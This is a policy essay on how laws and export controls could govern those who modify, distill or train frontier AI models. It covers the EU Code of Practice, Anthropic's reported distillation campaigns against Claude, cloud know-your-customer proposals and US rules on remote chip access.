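Staged release can give defenders time to fix their software, but that head start may be short. On Anthropic's version of the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. As ordinary models catch up, safety depends increasingly on how well their safeguards work.

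OpenAI has also restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though the company plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

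Withholding the weights is the strictest of these instruments, and the others largely depend on it. Once people can download a model, they can fine-tune it without showing identification, submitting their data or waiting for approval. But when the weights are withheld, nobody outside the company can study the model fully, run it on their own machines or keep using it if the developer withdraws it. Defenders of open models consider this loss very large. Withholding the weights also doesn't prevent distillation.

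### What the EU's Code asks developers to assume

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out some of these expectations in a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing is voluntary. Signatories can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

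Signatories have to assume that other people will try to change their models and will sometimes succeed. Their tests must therefore bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant "misuse actors" could, using methods such as fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding. If a criminal group could plausibly fine-tune a model to make it better at hacking, the developer should try something similar before release. To the extent that its case for release relies on safeguards, the developer must also test whether they withstand fine-tuning attacks.

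Signatories then add a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for the chance that someone gets around or disables the safeguards. Suppose a developer regards a score of 80 on a test of hacking skill as unacceptable. Its model scores 70 as released and 77 after the developer's own attempts to improve it. If outsiders could plausibly add another five points, the model could reach 82, so the developer should not treat it as safe.

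The developer also has to tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for the model. It must update its report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened that case, such as further training or new tools that change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. If someone else makes the change, the developer has a reasonable time to act after it learns of the problem. Signatories also have to tell those who modify their models about any channels for reporting serious incidents.

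The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be or how much compute a modifier might use. The developer chooses which misuse actors are relevant, and a developer that considers only weak attackers will overestimate its model's safety. The main protection against this is probably that the AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and can question it.

The Code fits fairly well with the one-third rule. Modifiers answer for changes above that threshold, and the original developer anticipates smaller ones in its safety margin. This division could work for a single modifier, but it is less convincing for a chain of them, because the original developer would have to anticipate the combined effect of changes by companies it may never hear of.

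A legal commentary on Mondaq links the Code to Claude Mythos. Anthropic has signed the Code, which lists limiting access to vetted users and not publishing the weights at first as examples of suitable safeguards. The commentary suggests that other frontier developers may soon have to restrict their models in the same way. They are not strictly obliged to, since staged access is only one of several examples, but a developer that released a comparable model to everyone would need good evidence that its other safeguards were enough.

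### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported the main documented case of outsiders copying a closed model's abilities. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic considers this a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

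| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive queries | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

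DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for almost four-fifths. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Moonshot also made Kimi K2.5, which Cursor turned into Composer 2. Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi models, if any, were trained on Claude's answers. If Kimi K2.5 was, some of Claude's abilities may have passed through Moonshot and Cursor into a product that American programmers use.

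A compute threshold would almost certainly miss copying on this scale. Suppose that each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. That makes 26 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through this material with a model of 100 billion parameters would take

6 × 10^11 × (2.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

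This is less than 0.2% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The real figure could be much higher, particularly if the company used Claude's outputs as tasks for reinforcement learning, but it would have to be more than 500 times higher to reach the threshold.

Anthropic responded by building tools to detect such traffic and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudulent customers used most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers. The post mentions banning accounts but no legal action against the three companies.

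Independent researchers cannot check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic published neither the account records nor the metadata. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* both attribute the accusation to Anthropic. The company writes that industry partners corroborated some of its findings, but it doesn't name the partners.

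The number of exchanges is the most credible part of Anthropic's account, since the company can count the traffic on its own service. The attribution is plausible, and Anthropic expresses high confidence in it, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see. The effect on the rival laboratories' models is the least certain part. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but the post doesn't include a measurement of how much any model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls.

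Even with these doubts, the case supports a duty on original developers. Many of the individual requests looked harmless, and only a company that could compare traffic across accounts could have noticed the pattern. But the case also suggests that a developer's restrictions can fail on a large scale, since all three companies were supposed to have no access. Anthropic gives no dates for the campaigns, so it is unclear how many exchanges took place after it introduced the ownership rule.

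### When the weights are already public

Critics can point out that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. It is hard to see how the state could hold Moonshot responsible for what a stranger does to a copy of Kimi K2.5 on a private server. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the duties they list would be impractical for open models. Under the Code, too, signatories no longer have to protect a model's weights against theft once they have published them.

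The best reply is that the developer still decides whether to publish the model. Before publishing, it can remove the safeguards itself, improve the model with the methods that modifiers are likely to use, and test how dangerous the result is. If the result is unacceptable, it can keep the weights private or train a version without the dangerous knowledge. Under the Code, safeguards must suit how the developer plans to distribute the model, so refusals that are good enough for a monitored service may not be enough for a model that people can download.

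This answers the objection for future models, at least where the developer is within the regulator's reach. It does nothing about models that are already public, and it is weaker against methods invented after a model's release. If someone discovers a cheap way to make models better at designing pathogens, the developer of a closed model can test it again and restrict access, but an open-weight developer can do little more than issue a warning.

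Early releases matter even more because the Code exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is logical, since a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than a free download. But each time a company publishes the weights of a stronger model, it raises the capability level below which other developers may leave their weights unprotected.

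### Closed models and large firms

Another objection is that strict duties favour closed models and the large companies that sell them. A closed developer can keep the risk acceptable by monitoring use, checking identities and closing accounts. An open-weight developer lacks these controls, so its model may fail an assessment that an equally capable closed model passes. Williams and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that developers who are responsible for other people's modifications may prohibit them, which would hold back useful work and entrench the developers' power.

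Treating open and closed models differently is to some extent justified, because a developer that can correct its mistakes poses less risk than one that can't. The burden on small companies is also easy to exaggerate. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, few of which come from small firms, and small and medium-sized signatories may give less detail in their reports. These points don't help a small company that wants to modify a large developer's model when the developer has forbidden it.

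Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a developer is restricting a model for safety or for commercial advantage. According to the commentary on Mondaq, until recently companies usually restricted their most advanced models for commercial reasons, as premium products for paying or strategic customers. Anthropic's safety reason for restricting Mythos is credible, but the company still decides which security firms get a tool that their competitors may lack.

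Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish their criteria for access and to let rejected applicants appeal. The Code sets a partial precedent by requiring signatories to publish suitable criteria for choosing the independent evaluators who test their models after release. It does not require them to publish criteria for customers who apply for restricted access or want to fine-tune.

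## The case for binding cloud providers

Moonshot cannot stop someone from retraining a downloaded copy of its model Kimi K2.5. But anyone doing a large training run will probably have to rent the chips. The company that owns them can refuse the order or stop the job, even if Moonshot never learns of it.

### Why rented chips are easier to control

Most companies that want to train a large model cannot sensibly buy the hardware. By Scher and colleagues' figures, performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would require 16,000 H100 chips worth about $500 million, plus a building and a great deal of electricity.

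In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that the cloud is a good place for a government to watch AI development. They name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of companies with the most advanced computing power. Other firms also rent out chips, but a regulator would still deal with far fewer companies than if it directly supervised those who modify models.

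Cloud providers also keep control that chip sellers give up. Once a chip is exported, the seller cannot take it back or decide how it is used, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster. A cloud customer gets only computing time, which the provider can cut off at any moment. The provider already knows how much each customer uses, since it bills by the chip-hour. A government could therefore allow small jobs, stop large ones, and change the threshold as circumstances change. Egan and Heim prefer this to a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. Under a ban, they expect US companies would lose business while China concentrated on building its own capacity or found it elsewhere.

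The argument is weaker for the largest developers, because some of them own their data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observe that the most advanced research takes place at, or in partnership with, the companies that run the biggest data centres. Google's cloud business, for example, would in effect be checking Google. Heim, Fist and colleagues would count internal use as providing computing power, so that a company couldn't escape the rules by using its own data centres. Egan and Heim are open to the same extension, but think the US government would probably need new legal authority for it.

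Rules for cloud providers don't reach companies that train models on their own chips, but this gap matters less for modifiers and newcomers. Most companies that own enough chips to train a frontier model are original developers, which existing laws already cover. The modifiers and newcomers that those laws miss are more likely to rent computing power.

### Egan and Heim's customer checks

The scheme is modeled on rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks would apply only to cloud customers whose total computing use passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so anyone who reached the threshold could afford the paperwork. The government would regularly review the threshold with industry,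 and might lower it as better algorithms achieved more with the same computing power, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

A provider would usually know about a large order well in advance, because customers who want thousands of chips have to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. If a customer's needs are uncertain, the provider would add up the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

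Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a start-up rents 16,000 H100 chips. The chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP a week, so the start-up would trigger the warnings after five and eight weeks, and by the tenth it would have to pass the checks or lose access. The total includes trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times the compute of its final training run. A company could therefore reach the threshold with a final run of only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all compute is stricter than a rule about finished models but much easier to apply, because the provider needn't work out which hours went into which model.

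The start-up would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number or equivalent, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or hold at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. The provider would record each owner's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number, then check the details against official registries.

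The 25% threshold covers more cases than Anthropic's ownership percentage. In the earlier example, a Beijing company indirectly owned 36% of a software firm. If one person owned the whole Beijing company, the provider would have to identify that person.

The start-up would then explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would watch for use that didn't fit the explanation, such as what looked like training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. The provider would also keep records of each decision to grant or deny access above the threshold, so that investigators could trace a dangerous model to whoever trained it.

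Providers would have to report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on US sanctions or export-control lists, companies with unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than leading models normally need. Many of the other suggested signs are links to a "country of concern", such as a director's current post at one of its research institutions or large data transfers to and from it. These signs may help find a foreign military's front company, but they would also flag ordinary scientific collaboration and do little to reveal a dangerous American customer.

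Egan and Heim would let cloud providers share information to catch customers who split a training run among several of them. Because the providers are competitors, this may require guidance or protection under US antitrust law. Cryptographic methods could let two providers identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

Egan and Heim also propose a new unit in the US Department of Commerce to design the scheme with industry, update it and enforce it. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, fine providers that deliberately broke the rules, and perhaps pay rewards to employees who reported violations. With so few customers above the threshold, officials could also investigate some of them directly. At first, providers would understand the technology much better than the officials supervising them, so Egan and Heim recommend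 bringing in outside researchers to keep the unit from depending on the companies it regulates.

### What a provider would do with one large order

Heim, Fist and colleagues widen the proposal from customer checks to four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They intend these roles to support rules on AI developers rather than replace them.

A hypothetical example makes the difference between the roles easier to see. The same start-up asks for its 16,000 chips for twelve weeks, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law requires a licence for training above 10^26 FLOP. No such licence exists today.

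| Role | What the provider would do with this order |
|---|---|
| Securing | Protect the data centre and network, so that nobody steals the training data or the finished weights |
| Keeping records | Store the start-up's identity and the number and type of chips it uses each week |
| Verifying | Check the identity, confirm that the job looks like one large training run, and confirm that the start-up holds a licence |
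| Enforcing | Refuse the order if there is no licence, or cut off access if the start-up breaks its conditions |

Security is the least controversial role for cloud providers, because their customers want it too. It also protects everyone else, since if a thief copies the weights during training, the developer's access limits no longer work, much as if the developer had published the model.

The records would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong. A regulator that discovered a dangerous model could use them to find out who had rented enough compute to train it and when. They could also show whether a developer had failed to report a training run above a legal threshold.

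Verification is more demanding for the provider. Heim and colleagues believe providers can probably tell a large training run from other work and estimate the compute it took. But a provider can't currently confirm what data a tenant trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the tenant's code and data. In the example, the provider could tell that the start-up was doing a very large training run, but not whether the model was meant for drug discovery or for weapons.

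Cloud providers can enforce limits more effectively than the others on whom lawmakers might put a duty, because they can cut off a tenant's computing power. A modifier that ignores the law won't restrain itself, and the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off the copies other people run. But the provider would be deciding whether another company can continue its business, and that company sometimes competes with the provider's own AI division. A licence issued by a public authority would reduce this danger, because the provider would only have to check whether the tenant had one. Letting providers judge for themselves which projects were safe would be much riskier.

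### The American attempt to require customer checks

The US government first took up the idea because foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them briefly and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the official term for rented computing. The department asked for public comments that September and received 21.

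In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and then rent it to others, would have to identify their own customers.

The Commerce Department combined both orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The proposal would have required every American cloud provider to have a written programme for identifying customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all customers, but verify the identity only of foreign customers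 and foreign beneficial owners. They would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

Resellers matter because the owner of the chips may not know who ultimately uses them. If Fireworks, which hosted Cursor's training, rented its chips from a larger cloud provider, that provider would know Fireworks was its customer but might not know about Cursor. The bureau would have treated American resellers as providers. An American provider could have worked with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar identification programme. A provider that received evidence that a reseller was not running one would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

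A provider would have sent the department a short report if a foreign customer was training an AI model covered by the rule, giving the customer's contact details, payment source and IP addresses. A provider that failed to report training it should have known about would also have broken the rule. Deliberate violations could have led to criminal penalties.

The proposal left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later notices, so it is hard to know how many modifiers it would have covered. It defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, which plainly includes fine-tuning. It also suggested that the conditions might refer to the compute used to pre-train the model. If the bureau had chosen that measure alone, even a small fine-tune of a very large open-weight model might have been reportable. If it had also set a minimum for the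 fine-tuning itself, most fine-tunes would not have been reportable.

The Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The identity checks for direct customers rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists on its website as a direction to propose know-your-customer rules, so this half of the proposal could probably proceed without a new order.

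The Department of Commerce does not seem to have finalized or formally withdrawn its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* records no event for the rule after comments closed in April 2024. These trackers are weaker evidence than an announcement from the department would be.

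The bureau returned to customer checks in November 2026, this time through an export control rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the rule, the bureau expects chip suppliers to keep records of whether foreign data centres check their customers for ownership or control from China and certain other countries. This duty is narrower than a general requirement to know who is renting computing power.

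### California's duties for cluster operators

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered domestic as well as foreign customers. Its duties for cluster operators would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the IP addresses and times of access, keep records of its compliance for seven years, and provide those records to the state's Attorney General on request. It would have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

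These duties cover three of the four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*: records, some verification, and at least the technical means of enforcement. Unlike the federal proposal, which would have required routine reports of large runs by foreign customers, the bill did not require operators to report large runs to the state routinely, so an official would have had to know there was something to ask about.

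The bill also defined a computing cluster so narrowly that some large orders would not have been covered. The machines had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. A provider whose whole cluster consisted of the 16,000 chips in the earlier example would have fallen well below that. Yet the start-up could have reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations on those chips in about ten weeks. A definition based only on the customer's total use would have covered such orders.

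SB 53 contains no duties of this kind for cluster operators.

### Which tenants no rule covers

Domestic customers are the largest gap. If an American start-up rents 16,000 chips from an American provider today, no federal AI rule requires the provider to verify the start-up's identity, keep a record of the run or report it to anyone. At this scale the provider will normally know who the customer is, because it has to bill them. California may require the start-up to produce a transparency report once it passes 10^26 operations. But if the start-up decides not to comply, the state has no other source that would automatically reveal the run.

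The 2024 proposal would have left this gap open even if the department had adopted it. Heim and colleagues recommend extending record-keeping and identity checks to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, since American companies can also produce dangerous models. Such a rule would also give foreign buyers less reason to pose as American.

Many foreign customers are also not covered. General sanctions law still prohibits dealings with listed people and companies, and the November 2026 rule concerns large-scale access for companies linked to China and certain other countries. An Indian or Brazilian company with no such links falls outside both. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for such a customer, but only if it rented from an American provider or through a reseller. The bureau expressly excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so a customer might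 have avoided the check by contracting with one.

Other governments have not clearly gone further. Heim and colleagues listed the EU, the UK and China, along with the US, as attempting to impose new reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers in 2024. But the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a company merely because it rents out computers. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious cybersecurity incidents, and the UK has similar rules in its Network and Information Systems Regulations. These laws fall under the first of the four roles, and they don't appear to require a cloud company to find out which customer is training a large model.

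China comes closest on identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires users of many network services to register under their real names, and Chinese cloud companies generally apply this to their customers. But the requirement doesn't seem to depend on how much computing power a customer buys, or to require a report when someone trains a frontier model.

### Cost, lost business and the high threshold

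Industry complaints about the 2024 proposal began with its scope. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. By contrast, the law firm Wilson Sonsini expected, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, that the rule would cover a comparatively narrow group, such as the best-known cloud companies and certain data-centre operators.

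The trade association probably overstated a valid point. The bureau called its own definition expansive, and the definition included free trials, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages quickly to distant users. These services may be useful to hackers, but they have little to do with training frontier models.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers might move to providers in other countries, depriving American companies of revenue and the United States of any chance to oversee those customers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, added in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could make foreign customers suspect the US government of interfering with their services. ITIF also found little public evidence that the proposal was necessary or would work. In the earlier consultation, some commenters had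 doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers.

The bureau tried to keep the cost down. Providers could design checks to suit their own services, small resellers could adopt a larger company's programme, and a provider with good security practices could apply for an exemption. The bureau also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers. These concessions would have helped, but a provider would still have had to verify every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server.

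Egan and Heim answer that a high threshold affects only a few customers at a few well-funded providers. Microsoft has called for KYC checks in AI, which suggests that at least one large provider considers them workable. Egan and Heim's reply to the complaint about cost is convincing, but it defends their own scheme better than it defends the 2024 proposal, whose identity checks would have caused most of the work and had no compute threshold. Only the training reports in that proposal depended on the kind of model.

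The threshold does less to prevent lost business. A customer about to spend tens of millions of dollars has good reason to compare providers, and may choose a foreign one if it values secrecy. Egan and Heim accept that a country acting alone could make its cloud companies less attractive and push such customers towards places with weaker rules. They would first try to persuade allies with many data centres to adopt similar rules, and would threaten to withhold American chips only if that failed. Heim and colleagues likewise say that the success of their scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

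A high threshold also misses most modifiers. The 1% fine-tune in the earlier example took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold, and a tenant could complete it in four weeks with about 240 H100 chips. Even the modifier who added 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model like DeepSeek-R1, and became a provider under EU guidance, would reach only about an eighth of that threshold.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary businesses and weaken the argument that the scheme is cheap. Egan and Heim instead suggest two tiers, with light identity checks for all customers and thorough ones for those near the frontier. The lower tier would at least give investigators a name after a dangerous fine-tune was discovered. But it would also bring back much of the cost that the industry objected to in 2024, so its checks would have to be very light, perhaps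 little more than verifying a company name and payment method.

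## The case for following the chips abroad

A customer who wants to avoid an American cloud provider's questions can rent from a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. But the chips there are often American designs, and the US government controls who may receive them. It can attach conditions to the chips to influence data centres that its rules for cloud companies don't reach.

This approach puts the duty on the chip seller and on whoever runs the foreign data centre. Only a few companies sell the most advanced chips, and an operator who wants the next generation has a strong reason to answer their questions. But the seller relies on the operator for information about the tenants.

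### Renting what a company may not buy

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A Beijing company could no longer have the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could still rent them from someone else there.

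The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself given companies reason to think renting was lawful. In 2009, it advised that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and describes it as widely cited.

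In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. By the mid-2020s, according to the National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

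The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected in October 2026 that overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a report by Deutsche Welle, adds that about three-quarters of this overseas capacity is in Southeast Asia, which would be about 18% of China's computing power at the end of 2026. The true share could be quite different, because these are one think tank's projections and operators seldom publish their customer lists.

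Named examples are scarcer. According to the same report, TikTok's parent company uses data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, and Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in Malaysia. This shows that large Chinese companies do some of their computing there, but not which chips they use or whether they train frontier models on them.

Some chips may also have been sent on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such smuggling was clearly illegal, while renting chips was legal under most readings of the law. Both happened in the same region, and BIS addressed them in one rule.

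### The licence duty and its threshold

BIS published that rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule's origin is unusual. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale reads the wording of the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

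In its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Chinese companies already need a licence to receive the chips, so BIS would also restrict their access to the same chips over a network. Its reasons include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, for use in a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule restricts large rentals without banning them outright.

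Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing speed. It equals the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832 in the National Law Review's table, so passing the threshold takes 758 of them. With newer chips, it takes only 334 Nvidia B200s or four racks of 72 B300s each.

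To compare this with the limits on training compute, one has to turn the threshold back into operations. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

No training run uses chips at their full speed all the time. If the tenant achieves 40% of the peak, a year of work (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) comes to

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

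This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 40%. The earlier examples use an estimate by Scher and colleagues that implies more than twice as much computation per chip. At that rate, 758 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 758 H100s were worth about $24 million in 2025, a small sum for a frontier developer. However, the threshold applies to the number of chips a data centre provides at one time, not to the total computation done on them. A Chinese company that stayed just below it for two years could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering the new licence requirement. Under Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, by contrast, the provider would keep a running total of the computation.

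The threshold also permits a great deal of fine-tuning. On the 40% assumption, 758 H100s could perform the 1% fine-tune from the earlier examples (6 × 10^23 FLOP) in just over three weeks. The rule will therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad much more than one that wants to modify an open-weight model.

### Linked sites and hidden customers

An operator can't escape the duty by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". These share resources and workloads and function as a unified whole, and they need only be connected digitally.

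According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at a site or across linked sites. If five Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s from one operator, their combined 15.8 million TPP is over the threshold, even though none of them could train a frontier model quickly. If one Chinese company instead rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,000 chips, but each operator provides only 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold. The sites might count as linked if the company joined them for a single training run, but an operator that didn't know about the other nine would have no reason to apply for a licence.

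The ultimate-parent test deals with foreign subsidiaries. It almost certainly covers the software firm in the earlier example, which a Beijing company controls through a holding company in Singapore.

BIS expects suppliers to document customer checks that go further than this test, because they include indirect ownership and control. The National Law Review reports that BIS explained that companies might otherwise restructure or spin off businesses to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that suppliers will have to look at control as well as ownership.

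Data centres may also have to check who their customers' customers are. Holland & Knight quotes a passage that extends the licence duty to a tenant from any other country if it trains AI models for a covered company, helps to train them, or provides the company with models. Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model for its own use, a case the passage doesn't mention. But if Cursor rented chips abroad to fine-tune a model on Moonshot's behalf, the data centre would be giving Moonshot indirect access.

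Export law already treats awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a supplier can't safely ignore obvious signs. The new rule adds a presumption of knowledge when the data centre doesn't answer the supplier's questions. Suppose a server maker is about to ship 2,000 chips to an operator in India, and the operator refuses to identify its tenants because its contracts are confidential. BIS will presume the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the company resolves the doubt before shipping.

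This presumption is probably the most important part of the rule, because a supplier would otherwise be safest asking no questions. Under it, an operator that keeps its customers secret risks losing its supply of chips. It may take time to work, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

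The duty continues after the sale. If an operator has no large Chinese customers when the chips arrive but takes one on a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. According to the National Law Review, the supplier must warn the recipient about this in advance and tell it to follow the know-your-customer guidance.

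### The older 50% test

A second test comes from an October 2023 rule that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered country. BIS now reads "for" to include exports on the entity's behalf. One example is exporting chips to a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning one that uses more than half of its compute, is a covered company.

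The two tests often give different answers. In the examples below, a single Chinese company rents the chips and all of them are H100s.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the Chinese company rents | TPP it receives | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Yes | Yes |
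| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |

The 50% test covers small data centres that mainly serve one Chinese customer, while the new threshold also covers large ones where a Chinese customer is only one of many. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator like the one in the second row would meet that condition but still need a licence under the new rule.

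### Five countries, one exception and a deadline

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. It considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries unacceptably high. Holland & Knight reports a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved organisations.

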